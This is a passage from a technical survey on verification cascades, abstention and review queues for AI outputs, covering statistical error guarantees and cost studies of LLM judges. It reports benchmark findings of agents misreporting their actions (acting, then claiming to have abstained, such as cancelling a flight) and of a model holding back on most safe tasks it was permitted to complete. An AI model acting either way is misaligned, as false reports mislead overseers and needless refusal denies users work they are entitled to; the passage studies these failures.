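So far, d has been fixed, but an abstention can become more harmful the longer it lasts. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, consider social media posts waiting for review. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or 4 million posts a month per reviewer, so nearly all decisions have to be automatic. A harmful post does damage if it stays visible while waiting for review, and the review can no longer help once people have stopped viewing the post.

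Two fixed thresholds work badly here because the numbers of borderline posts and reviewers both vary. At busy times, too many posts fall between the thresholds and go to review, while at quiet times reviewers sit idle and mistakes go through. To decide whether to send a post to review, Lykouris and Weng propose comparing the loss a review would prevent with the number of similar posts already waiting. In their simulations, this did substantially better than rules that ignore the queue.

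A queue forms whenever reviews need more time than reviewers have, which *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states as an inequality. If a cascade sends 100 patches a day to people and each takes 20 minutes to review, the reviews need about 33 hours a day. Five reviewers working six hours each provide 30 hours, so the backlog grows by ten patches a day.

Delays become serious well before that point. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a queueing model in which the average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the reviewers' capacity in use. This factor is 4 when reviewers are busy 80% of the time and 19 at 95%, so the wait becomes nearly five times as long.

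The decision to send a case for review should therefore account for the delay it causes for every case behind it. Wang and Rachev (2026) prove in *Operating Imperfect AI* that when this delay is counted, the best policy escalates fewer cases as the queue grows. It escalates more when the automatic system becomes less reliable, which lengthens the queue just when reviewers are most needed. Beyond a certain workload, no policy in their model can keep both the errors and the queue under control.

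Their model has to act automatically on every case it does not escalate, whereas a verification cascade can also withhold an output without review. In the earlier example, making review more expensive raised the lower threshold far more than it reduced the upper one. When mistakes are serious, a long review queue should mainly lead the cascade to abstain immediately on doubtful outputs that it would otherwise send to review.

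Overload can also make the reviews worse. Bartolucci and Vivo show that reviewers who want to limit delays check fewer outputs and spend less time on those they do check. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners who had less time per application after a promotion searched less and granted more patents. Those patents were less likely to be valid on average. If a rushed reviewer in the example released 10% of wrong outputs, asking for a review would be better than abstaining only when the probability that the output is correct was above 0.65, compared with 0.20 for a perfect reviewer.

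The losses can also fall mainly on a few groups or kinds of case. Suppose a cascade abstains on 5% of 900 routine outputs and 60% of 100 unusual ones. Its overall coverage is 89.5%, but its coverage of unusual cases is only 40%. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) found that, in data sets with one rare class, Chow's rule with arbitrarily chosen thresholds usually withheld many of the rare cases. On most of the data sets, the method with the fewest errors on the rare class did so by withholding a large share of cases. Operators should therefore report coverage separately for each important group.

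A system can also look safe because it does very little. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) tested seven models on 120 hazardous simulated tasks, in which an agent should pause, and 24 safe ones, in which it had everything it needed, including permission. Claude Opus 4.6 held back on 61.7% of the hazardous tasks but completed only 7 of the safe ones. With written instructions to pause when in doubt, it held back on 75.8% of the hazardous tasks and completed only 2 of the safe ones. A separate program that checked each action before it ran did better on both, blocking 90% of the hazardous tasks and allowing 19 of the safe ones. The safe-task figures are rough because there were so few tasks, but reporting only the hazardous tasks would have hidden how few safe ones the model completed.

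### Can agents tell when not to act?

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that penalises agents both for acting when they should abstain and for abstaining when they should act. It has 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments with working tools. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, such as a missing parameter or conflicting records, so the agent should act on one and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. It gets credit only if it handles both correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that decides at random whether to act scores at most 25%.

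The 17 models handled 45.7% of pairs correctly on average, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 59.5%. On average, models acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and abstained correctly on 59.1% of those they should not. Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro (59.4%), but it was slightly better at abstaining (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%), while Gemini was much better at acting (90.5%) than at abstaining (65.4%). The newest models tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so later models may do better. However, models that improved at tasks did not always improve at abstaining. Newer Claude and Gemini models abstained more accurately than their predecessors, but newer models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at acting and worse at abstaining.

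Agents were best at noticing that they lacked a suitable tool (67% of pairs) and worst at noticing conflicting evidence (28%). They were about equally likely to abstain whether the task would change something or only produce a report. When the warning sign appeared during the task, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen it in a tool's result.

When an agent should have abstained, its run ended in one of four ways:

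| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Withheld the action and said so | 59.9% |
| Went ahead without objecting | 19.7% |
| Withheld the action but did not say so | 17.8% |
| Acted, then claimed to have abstained | 2.6% |

The last outcome is rare but especially dangerous, because the user believes that nothing has happened. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. A cascade that checks only the agent's final message would miss the cancellation. The cascade also has to check each hard-to-undo action before the agent carries it out, and use the tools' records to establish what happened.

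### What can follow an abstention

The cost d depends on what happens to the output next. Human review is the most general option, but the reviewer needs context. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend telling the reviewer what the agent tried, which condition it could not meet and what the reviewer has to decide.

If information is missing, asking for it may be faster than abstaining. For example, an agent told to "give Sarah a bonus" should ask which Sarah, how much and for what reason, instead of just saying that it needs more details. If the agent cannot tell whether an earlier step worked, it can run one limited check and hand over the task if that fails. If it lacks permission, it should describe the exact action and its consequences and ask for approval.

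A system can release a partial result when the output has separable parts. If a summary has nine supported claims and one doubtful one, the system can remove the doubtful claim and release the rest, provided that the rest still makes sense and the reader is told that something is missing. A patch is harder to divide because half a fix may break the program.

The remaining option is a safe default, such as leaving the code or the flight booking unchanged, but doing nothing is not always safe. A post awaiting review has to be visible or hidden, and Lykouris and Weng choose whichever has the lower expected loss. Suppose a post has a 10% chance of being harmful, and the loss is 20 for leaving a harmful post up and 1 for hiding a harmless one. The expected loss is 2 if the post stays visible and 0.9 if it is hidden, so the platform should hide it until someone has reviewed it, even though it is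 probably harmless.

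## What can be guaranteed about the outputs that are released?

An operator can guarantee a limit on a cascade's errors, but only for a particular error measure and under certain assumptions. A low error rate in a sample does not guarantee a low true error rate. If a cascade releases 20 labelled outputs and all are correct, its true released-error rate could still be 10%, since a cascade with that rate has a 12% chance of getting 20 in a row right. Three recent methods account for this sampling error. One limits the released-error rate, another limits false acceptances and false rejections, and the third limits system risk.

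### Limiting the released-error rate

Suppose an operator labels n outputs that the cascade would release and finds no errors. If the true error rate among released outputs were 5%, this would happen with probability 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 10% at n = 45. So 45 correct outputs with no errors are enough to certify an error rate of at most 5% at 90% confidence. A cascade with a higher error rate would pass this test less than 10% of the time. Certifying a limit of 1% at the same confidence takes 230 outputs, again with no errors.

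If the sample contains errors, the operator needs more labels, and the exact binomial bound determines how many. For k errors among n outputs, the bound is the highest error rate at which a sample of that size would still contain k or fewer errors at least 10% of the time. The operator can certify any limit at or above the bound.

| Errors found | Outputs needed for a 5% limit | Outputs needed for a 1% limit |
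|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 230 |
| 1 | 77 | 388 |
| 2 | 105 | 531 |

Only outputs that the cascade would release count towards these numbers. If it releases half of the outputs it receives, an operator who samples at random from all of them needs to label about twice as many.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, used this bound to set the thresholds in a cascade of model judges. Each judge decides which of two responses is better, so the output to release is the verdict itself. A verdict counts as wrong if most human annotators preferred the other response. The method has three steps:

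1. **Estimate confidence.** The judge sees a few examples of one annotator's past choices and gives a probability that this annotator would prefer response A. It repeats this with examples from other annotators, five in the main tests. If the five probabilities are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, their average is 0.70, so the judge chooses A with a confidence of 0.70. Jung and colleagues call this "simulated annotators".
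2. **Bound the error rate.** For a given threshold, the operator counts the wrong verdicts among the labelled comparisons that the judge would accept, and calculates the binomial bound.
3. **Search from strict to loose.** The operator starts at a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and lowers it for as long as the bound stays within the limit. The last threshold that passes is the one to use.

The order of the search matters because if an operator tried 100 thresholds and kept the loosest one that passed, an unsafe threshold could easily pass by luck. With a fixed order, the search can approve an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one it tests passes, which happens at most 10% of the time. The strictest thresholds may accept too few comparisons to certify anything, so for a 5% limit the search has to start at a threshold that accepts at least 45. The operator should choose that starting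 threshold without looking at the labels.

In a cascade, each later judge's threshold is set using the comparisons that earlier judges left undecided. The cascade's error rate is a weighted average of the judges' error rates, so it stays within the limit if all of theirs do. To keep the total chance of failure at 10%, Jung and colleagues divide it equally among the judges. With three judges, each has a 3.3% chance of failure, so each needs 67 error-free outputs instead of 45 for a 5% error limit.

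Scores from simulated annotators were much better calibrated than the judge's own probabilities. For GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot responses, the average calibration error fell from 0.217 to 0.095. It still fell to 0.113 when the examples had random labels, so most of the improvement did not come from imitating real annotators.

The main test used summaries of online posts and three judges that are now old: Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. Jung and colleagues aimed for 90% agreement with the human majority and repeated the calibration 1,000 times, each time with a different random set of 500 labelled comparisons.

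| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, every verdict | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, confidence of at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, loosest threshold with under 10% error in the sample | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade with the binomial bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The cascade met the target about as often as the guarantee requires, and the two cheaper judges gave more than half of its verdicts. Choosing a threshold from the sample's error rate alone gave similar coverage but missed the target in more than half of the runs.

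### Newer tests of the same guarantee

Later results are less reassuring. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, tested the method on four datasets with two cascades of open models, the largest being GPT-OSS-120B. At least 90% of runs should have met the target of 85% agreement. With simulated annotators, only two of the eight combinations of dataset and cascade reached that 90%. In the other six, between 37.0% and 74.0% of runs met the target. Jin and colleagues then trained a small network to estimate confidence. This raised the share of runs that met the target in all eight combinations, but only the same two reached 90%.

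They attribute the failures to the assumption that the error rate falls as confidence rises, which was not always true in their data. This is probably not the full explanation, because a search that stops at the first failed threshold is safe even without this assumption. A poor confidence score should only make such a search stop early, which lowers coverage. The assumption matters if the search continues past a failure.

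Chance may explain some of the shortfall, because a cascade whose true agreement is just above 85% will score below 85% on many test sets. But chance cannot explain the worst results. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless responses, cascades that used the judges' own probabilities released more than half of the verdicts and missed the target in every run. An operator should therefore check the finished cascade on labelled data that was not used to set its thresholds.

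*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) offers a weaker guarantee that needs fewer labels. It limits the released-error rate on average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn, whereas the binomial bound limits it for 90% of those sets. With a 5% limit, each correct accepted verdict in the sample adds 0.05 points, each wrong one subtracts 0.95, and a threshold passes if the total is at least 1. A threshold therefore needs 20 accepted verdicts to pass with no errors, 40 with one error or 60 with two, compared with 45, 77 and 105 under the binomial bound.

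In tests with a 10% limit, the average released-error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9%. Many individual runs therefore probably exceeded 10%, which this guarantee allows. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, coverage ranged from 25% for the smallest judge to 54% for the largest.

Badshah and colleagues also replaced simulated annotators with a simpler signal mentioned earlier, the judge's average probability over both orders of the two responses. For Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench, this signal separated correct verdicts from mistakes with an AUROC of 0.777, compared with 0.600 for simulated annotators, and used two model calls instead of five.

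Other work extends these guarantees to different tasks. According to *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), a judge's confidence can stop tracking human agreement when it chooses among several responses instead of two. The paper's method first narrows the responses to a shortlist that probably contains the one people prefer, then picks one or abstains. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), the judge checks whether answers are correct. If it is uncertain, it searches the web for evidence, and it abstains if it is still uncertain.

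### Limiting false acceptances and false rejections

The methods above set their thresholds once, before use. Kiyani and colleagues, whose two-threshold rule appeared earlier, also developed Selective Strong Verification, an algorithm that keeps adjusting the thresholds during use. It aims for a false acceptance rate of at most α and a false rejection rate of at most β.

For each output, the cascade compares the cheap score with the two current thresholds:

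- If the score lies between them, the expensive check always runs.
- If the score is above the acceptance threshold, the cascade usually accepts the output. With a small probability, it runs the expensive check first and follows that verdict.
- If the score is below the rejection threshold, the cascade usually rejects the output, again with a small probability of running the expensive check first.

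The thresholds move only after an expensive check. In the updates below, q is the probability that the cascade would run the expensive check on that output, and q is 1 between the thresholds. The step size η controls how fast the thresholds move.

| Expensive verdict | Cheap score | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Above the acceptance threshold | Raise that threshold by η(1 − α)/q |
| Wrong | Anywhere else | Lower the acceptance threshold by ηα/q |
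| Correct | Below the rejection threshold | Lower that threshold by η(1 − β)/q |
| Correct | Anywhere else | Raise the rejection threshold by ηβ/q |

The algorithm also stops the two thresholds from crossing.

Suppose α is 5%, η is 0.01, the acceptance threshold is 0.90, and the cascade checks a fraction q = 0.1 of the outputs that score above it. If a check finds that an output with a score of 0.95 is wrong, the threshold rises by 0.01 × (1 − 0.05)/0.1 = 0.095, to 0.995. A wrong output with a score of 0.60, in the escalation band, lowers the threshold by only 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. These changes cancel on average when 5% of wrong outputs score above the threshold. Dividing by q makes each confident mistake that is found count ten times, because the checks find only one in ten of them.

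The random checks on confident outputs are essential. If a new version of the model writes more persuasive mistakes, nearly every output could score above the acceptance threshold. Without random checks, the cascade would accept all of those outputs without running the expensive verifier, and the threshold would stay where it was. Random checks send some of them to the verifier, and the threshold rises when it finds mistakes.

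The guarantee makes no assumptions about which outputs arrive or how good the cheap verifier is. Its only source of chance is the algorithm's own random choice of what to check. However, it allows the false acceptance rate to exceed α by a margin that shrinks as wrong outputs accumulate. After N wrong outputs, the margin at confidence 1 − δ is

(1 + 2η/q)/(ηN) + √(2 ln(4/δ)/(Nq)) + ln(4/δ)/(3Nq),

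where q is now the lowest checking probability. The false rejection rate has the same margin, with N counting correct outputs. With the values in the example and 90% confidence, the guaranteed limit on false acceptances after 1,000 wrong outputs is 45%, although the target is 5%. After 100,000 wrong outputs, it is 7.8%. Checking more of the confident outputs tightens the limit but requires more expensive calls.

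Kiyani and colleagues measured rates much closer to the targets. When both targets were 5%, the final rates on MATH problems were between 4.3% and 5.3%.

They also tested the algorithm on small Sudoku puzzles. A language model proposed one digit at a time, and the cascade had to accept or reject each digit before the model continued.

| Method | Accuracy | Expensive calls per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
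| Expensive check on every digit | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Both error targets at 0.1% | 43.1% | 3.31 |
| Both error targets at 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Both error targets at 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Both error targets at 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Cheap check only | 33.6% | 0 |

With targets of 1%, the cascade kept about 90% of the accuracy gained from the expensive check while making 46% fewer expensive calls. Tightening the targets to 0.1% used more calls without solving more puzzles. The targets apply to individual digits, not whole puzzles. One wrong digit often makes a puzzle unsolvable, so a false acceptance rate of 1% can spoil more than 1% of puzzles.

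On the hardest MATH problems, the algorithm saved less. It reached 60% accuracy with 2 expensive calls per problem, while running the expensive check on everything reached 63.5% with 2.8 calls.

Meeting both targets does not guarantee a low released-error rate, because that rate also depends on the share of incoming outputs that are wrong. If 90% of incoming outputs are wrong, a cascade that accepts 5% of wrong outputs and 95% of correct ones has a released-error rate of 32%.

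### Limiting system risk

At most one stage of a cascade accepts any given answer, so the system risk is exactly the sum of the stages' contributions. Sun and colleagues use this property in their method, Compositional Conformal Risk Control. For example, if a three-stage cascade receives 1,000 questions and its stages release 12, 5 and 3 wrong answers, the contributions are 1.2%, 0.5% and 0.3%, and the system risk is 2%.

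Released-error rates can't be added this way. If those stages release 600, 80 and 20 answers in total, their released-error rates are 2%, 6.25% and 15%, while the cascade's is 20/700, or 2.9%.

The operator can therefore set a budget for system risk and give each stage a share. The method then works as follows:

1. **Set the thresholds.** Using one set of labelled questions, the operator tries several ways of dividing the budget and finds thresholds that keep every stage within its share.
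2. **Choose a version.** On a second set of questions, the operator compares the resulting cascades and keeps the one with the lowest cost relative to its accuracy.
3. **Certify each stage.** The chosen cascade runs on a new set of questions for each stage. If the stage releases m wrong answers in a set of n questions, it passes when (m + 1)/(n + 1) is no larger than its share of the budget.
4. **Deploy or fall back.** The cascade goes into use only if every stage passes. Otherwise, a fallback policy that the operator chose in advance takes over.

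The certification questions must be new because thresholds that did well on the first two sets may have done so partly by luck. The added 1 counts the next, unseen question as another error. Sun and colleagues used 255 questions to set the thresholds, 1,000 to choose a version, and 318, 318 and 384 to certify the three stages. With 318 questions, a stage with a 1% share can pass with at most two errors, and a stage with a share below about 0.3% cannot pass even with none.

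This guarantee, like the one from Badshah and colleagues, holds on average over possible certification sets. It does not require the stages to make independent mistakes.

The experiments used three small models: Llama-3.2-3B, GLM-4-9B and Qwen3-14B. The main results are for a budget of 45%, which would allow the cascade to accept wrong answers to nearly half of all questions.

| | MMLU | GSM8K | HellaSwag |
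|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate of the cheapest model alone | 25.3% | 45.3% | 58.3% |
| System risk of the cascade | 16.7% | 23.7% | 35.0% |
| Accuracy of the cascade | 83.3% | 75.3% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy of the middle model alone | 85.0% | 86.7% | 69.3% |
| Smallest budget that passed | 35% | 30% | 40% |

On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, the cheapest model could have answered every question and stayed well within the 45% budget. On all three benchmarks, the middle model alone was more accurate than the cascade and cost less. The experiments therefore show that the certification procedure can run, but they give no practical reason to use this cascade.

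The smallest passing budgets are lower, but an operator cannot simply adopt them, because the guarantee covers only a budget fixed before certification. Trying several budgets and keeping the smallest that passes would invalidate the guarantee.

Dividing the budget among the stages shows which one needs attention, but it can also make a cascade fail certification when its total is within budget. On GSM8K with a budget of 25%, the three stages' certification figures added up to 18.2%. Certification still failed because the last stage's figure was 3.12% and its share of the budget was 3.07%. That stage could not use the others' unused budget, though it would have passed with one fewer wrong answer.

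The guarantee also excludes the last-resort answers described earlier. These tests produced only three among 300 GSM8K questions and none on the other two benchmarks. Failed certification leaves a more serious gap, because the fallback policy then answers every question and all of its errors count as zero.

### What the guarantees assume

| | Jung and colleagues | Kiyani and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
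|---|---|---|---|
| Error measure | Released-error rate | False acceptance and false rejection rates | System risk |
| Source of truth | Majority of human annotators | Expensive verifier | Reference answers |
| Must new data resemble the labelled data? | Yes | No | Yes |
| How the guarantee holds | For most calibration sets | With high probability, plus a shrinking margin | On average over certification sets |

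A guarantee based on old data becomes less reliable the more new data differ from it. An operator who certifies a cascade on patches from one coding agent cannot assume that the limit holds for patches from another. Jung and colleagues tested this kind of change by calibrating a cascade on responses from some chatbots and evaluating it on responses from others. The cascade still met its target in more than 90% of runs, for every target from 70% to 90% agreement. That is encouraging, but the change was fairly mild because the new responses came from the same evaluation platform.

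The results from Sun and colleagues suggest that certification and test questions can differ in difficulty even when they come from the same benchmark. On MMLU, the certification figures for the three stages add up to 40.6%, but the system risk on the test questions was only 16.7%. With about 300 questions in each set, chance cannot plausibly explain such a large gap, so the certification questions were probably much harder. This made the cascade look worse than it was, but easier certification questions could have led to an unsafe cascade being certified.

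*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026) explains that selecting confident outputs can itself create a mismatch. Suppose an operator sets a threshold that exactly half of the calibration outputs pass, then uses the same outputs to estimate the error rate above it. The threshold depends on the calibration outputs but not on the new output, so the new output is no longer interchangeable with them. The operator can fix this by including the new output's score when calculating the threshold, which means recalculating it for every output, or by setting the threshold on separate data, as Sun and colleagues do.

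Selective Strong Verification avoids the problem of matching data, but the operator has to keep running expensive checks for as long as the cascade runs. Its limit on the false acceptance rate applies to the whole stream so far, not to any particular period. If a cascade accepts 4% of the first 9,000 wrong outputs and 14% of the next 1,000, its overall rate is still exactly 5%.

All three methods also depend on trusted labels. If the expensive verifier or the annotators are wrong, the guarantee limits how often released outputs disagree with them, not how often those outputs are wrong. Suppose an operator certifies that at most 5% of released outputs disagree with the labels, but 2% of those labels are wrong. Up to 7% of released outputs could then be wrong.

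Label errors can be much more common than that. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra agreed with 88.4% of the original HaluEval labels, but with 98.3% of the labels on 240 answers after people had corrected those labels. An operator who relied on the original labels might conclude that no cascade ending in GPT-6 Astra could reach 95% accuracy while giving a verdict on every answer.

### When the average hides a bad group

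Even with matching data and perfect labels, a limit on the average error rate says little about any particular group of outputs. Suppose an operator certifies that at most 5% of released patches are wrong, and the cascade then releases 1,000:

| Patches | Released | Wrong | Released-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine changes | 900 | 18 | 2% |
| Changes to login and payment code | 100 | 30 | 30% |
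| All | 1,000 | 48 | 4.8% |

The cascade is within its limit, yet three in ten of the released patches to the most sensitive code are wrong. Limits on system risk or on false acceptances can also be met while one kind of output has a high error rate. Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own method, which uses only the cheap check's score, and not the kind of output, to decide whether to run the expensive check.

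The remedy is to set thresholds and certify limits separately for each important group, which takes many more labels. Certifying a 5% limit for the login and payment patches takes at least 45 released patches from that group with no errors. The group makes up a tenth of releases, so a random sample would need about 450 released patches to include 45 from the group. Sampling the group directly is better. If the operator wants 90% confidence that the limits hold for ten groups at once, each group needs 99% confidence, which raises the minimum from 45 to 90 patches per group. The operator cannot certify a group with too few labels and should send its patches to a reviewer even when their scores are high.

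## How much do cascades save, and what do they cost in errors?

A cascade's saving depends mainly on what share of outputs need the expensive check. If every output takes a first check that costs c₁, and a share e go on to a second check that costs c₂, the average cost is c₁ + ec₂, which saves a fraction 1 − e − c₁/c₂ compared with running only the second check. If the first check costs 1% as much as the second and 30% of outputs go on, the saving is 69%. Measured savings range from about 9% to more than 95%. Selective Strong Verification, for example, cut expensive calls on Sudoku puzzles by 46%.

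The formula doesn't account for errors. A cascade keeps the cheap verifier's mistakes on every output it does not escalate, and the most harmful kind of mistake can become more common even when overall accuracy stays the same.

### Checking claims against evidence

In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, published in October 2026, Alden Do Rosario and Kirollos Atef tested a cascade that decides whether a document supports a claim. They used 495 claims, 45 from each of 11 datasets. Human annotators had marked 297 as supported and 198 as unsupported. Two models judged every claim: Jev, which returns a verdict and a probability but writes no text, and GPT-6 Astra, which was instructed to answer in one word. The cascade used Jev's verdict when Jev's confidence was high enough and Astra's verdict otherwise.

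| | Balanced accuracy | False acceptance rate | Claims sent to Astra | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 73.27% | 23.2% | 0% | $0.05 |
| Cascade | 74.10% | 19.2% | 29.9% | $2.92 |
| Astra alone | 73.83% | 14.1% | 100% | $8.93 |
| Astra alone, high reasoning effort | 74.11% | 13.1% | 100% | $10.70 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims rejected. The study calculates it for each dataset and then averages the 11 results.

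The cascade cost about a third as much as Astra alone, with similar balanced accuracy. The difference of 0.27 points has a 95% interval from −3.9 to 4.2, so either could be several points better. But the cascade accepted 19.2% of the unsupported claims, while Astra accepted 14.1%. That gap has an interval from 1.5 to 9.1 points, but it narrowly misses the usual significance threshold after correction for the paper's 13 tests (p = 0.057). The gap between Jev alone and Astra alone is larger and remains significant after the correction.

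Astra is stricter than Jev but not more accurate overall. The paper's counts imply that Astra accepted 28 unsupported claims to Jev's 46 but rejected 79 supported ones to Jev's 54, so Astra made 107 errors and Jev made 100. Of the claims they accepted, 11.4% of Astra's and 15.9% of Jev's were unsupported.

These figures give a rough price for each false acceptance avoided. With the same mix of claims, 400 in every 1,000 would be unsupported. Moving from Jev alone to the cascade prevents about 16 false acceptances for an extra $2.87, or 18 cents each. Moving from the cascade to Astra alone prevents another 20 for a further $6.01, or 30 cents each. An operator who loses much more than 30 cents from a wrongly approved claim, and little from a wrongly rejected one, would be better off paying for Astra on every claim.

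Do Rosario and Atef have a commercial interest in the subject, since Do Rosario founded and leads CustomGPT.ai, whose product includes claim verification, and Atef works there. The company is also a paying customer of both models' vendors. They say that neither vendor gave them discounts or reviewed the paper. They released their predictions and code, and they report several results that count against the cascade.

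### What random escalation shows

The most important of those results comes from a control that sent claims to Astra at random instead of by Jev's confidence. It sent 30.9% of claims, cost $2.81 per 1,000, and had a balanced accuracy of 73.36%. That was 0.47 points below Astra alone, with an interval for the difference from −5.4 to 4.4, so this cascade was also not statistically distinguishable from Astra.

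A random choice can't pick out Jev's mistakes, so its expected accuracy must lie between those of the two models:

0.691 × 73.27 + 0.309 × 73.83 ≈ 73.4.

Jev's and Astra's accuracy differed by only 0.56 points, so any mixture of their verdicts would have been about as accurate as Astra. The cascade's similar accuracy is therefore not evidence that Jev is less confident when it is wrong. The cascade saved money by sending fewer claims to Astra, and it would have done so however it chose them. Judged by accuracy alone, the best choice would be to send Astra no claims, which would cost five cents.

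Random escalation would be much less likely to match a cascade if the two models differed more in accuracy. If the cheap model were right 60% of the time and the expensive one 90%, escalating 30% of cases at random would give 69% accuracy. A cascade that reached 85% with the same number of escalations would have to be escalating the cheap model's errors more often than chance.

The reason to prefer the cascade over Jev alone is therefore that it accepts fewer unsupported claims, but here too the confidence score added little. Random escalation at the same rate would be expected to accept 0.691 × 23.2% + 0.309 × 14.1% = 20.4% of unsupported claims. Escalating by confidence accepted 19.2%, or about two fewer claims out of 198.

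The confidence score may still be useful. It beat random choice at all six escalation rates tested, though most of the margins were too small to confirm with 495 claims. The signal also had plenty of room to improve. If the cascade had sent Astra exactly the claims that Jev got wrong, it would have reached 82.9% by escalating only 20.2% of claims, at $1.60 per 1,000.

### Choosing a threshold on the test items

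To get the cascade's 74.10%, Do Rosario and Atef chose thresholds on one part of the data and scored them on another. They split the claims into five parts, chose the best threshold on four and applied it to the fifth, repeating this until every claim had a verdict. They ran the whole procedure with 200 different splits. Using the same stored verdicts but choosing the threshold on the same 495 claims used for scoring raised the result by 1.72 points, to 75.82%.

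The extra points come from luck, because choosing the threshold with the highest measured accuracy favours one that happened to do well on those claims. The same problem led Sun and colleagues to certify their cascade on new questions.

Balanced accuracy makes the problem worse here because some of its parts are calculated from very few claims. One dataset, RAGTruth, contributed only four unsupported claims. Correctly rejecting one more of them adds 25 points to the share of the dataset's unsupported claims that are rejected, 12.5 points to its balanced accuracy, and 1.1 points to the overall average.

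Choosing and scoring the threshold on the same claims also understated the cost. That threshold escalated 17.2% of claims, at a cost of $1.62 per 1,000 claims. When the choice and the scoring used separate claims, the averages were 29.9% and $2.92. Do Rosario had quoted the lower cost in an earlier article, and the paper corrects that figure.

The size of this bias depends on the sample and on how many thresholds the operator tries, so subtracting 1.72 points from other studies' results would not reliably correct them. An operator can avoid the bias by setting the threshold before measuring accuracy on new outputs.

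### The same model as a judge

In their September 2026 study of Jev, Li and colleagues tested the judges on 1,500 response pairs from RewardBench, 350 pairs from JudgeBench, 3,000 HaluEval answers, and 150 final answers to compare with a trusted reference. Jev cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments and Astra cost $12.18.

For each pair of responses, Jev judged both orders. The cascade accepted Jev's choice if Jev's average confidence was at least 0.9, and otherwise used Astra's. The team set this threshold on 96 pairs and tested it on 1,610 others. They later ran the cascade on 570 pairs from two new tasks, with stricter thresholds set by the guard-band method described earlier.

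| Test pairs | Jev alone | Cascade | Astra alone | Escalated | Cost relative to Astra alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 24.8% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 64.8% | 67% |
| New tasks (570) | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74.2% | 76% |

The cascade saved the least on the task where Jev was weakest. On that task, one of the new ones, which used other JudgeBench responses, the cascade escalated 89% of pairs and saved only 9%. It also saved less time on the new tasks. In a live run on 510 of the earlier pairs, its median response time was 0.27 seconds, compared with 2.10 for Astra alone. On the new tasks, its median was 1.87 seconds, compared with 1.91 for Astra alone, because most pairs had to wait for both judges.

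The same method failed when the second judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. It set a threshold of 0.7, and the resulting cascade was 4.8 points less accurate on JudgeBench than GPT-5.6 Sol alone. Only 32 of the 96 pairs used to set the threshold came from JudgeBench.

Li and colleagues concluded that Jev's confidence usefully locates its errors, while Do Rosario and Atef could not show that it did better than chance. Part of the reason is sample size. The 1.2-point advantage over random escalation that Li and colleagues measured on 4,850 items would be hard to detect with 495 claims. The overlap between the two models' errors also differed greatly between tasks:

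| | Claims (495) | JudgeBench (350) |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 354 | 266 |
| Only Astra right | 34 | 60 |
| Only Jev right | 41 | 9 |
| Both wrong | 66 | 15 |

On JudgeBench, Astra corrected 80% of Jev's errors and rarely erred where Jev was right, so escalation was likely to help. On the claims, Astra corrected only 34% of Jev's errors and was wrong on 41 claims that Jev got right, so escalating every claim would have introduced more errors than it corrected. A cascade can still improve accuracy in that situation if it escalates the right items, as it did on RewardBench, where Jev and Astra were about equally accurate. But Jev's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes on RewardBench than on the claims.

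A cascade's apparent gain also depends on the model chosen for comparison. On all 1,500 RewardBench pairs, the cascade scored 93.8% and Astra 92.5%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 94.3%. Across the 4,850 items, GPT-5.6 Sol alone was 1.1 points more accurate than Astra at half the cost. Using Sol as the second judge gave 91.2% accuracy at 17% of Astra's cost, although the team measured this on the same items they used to examine the thresholds.

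A second September study, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), compared cascades with the best single judge throughout. Jev and three fairly cheap language models assessed 5,003 combinations of a text and a criterion, such as whether an essay's grammar deserves a 3 or a 4. The texts came from nine sets of essays, chatbot replies and other writing with human ratings. With thresholds chosen on separate data, a cascade from Jev to one of the language models beat the best single judge by at most 1.5 points and did worse on six of the nine sets. On seven sets, though, a cascade matched the best language model for less than half its cost.

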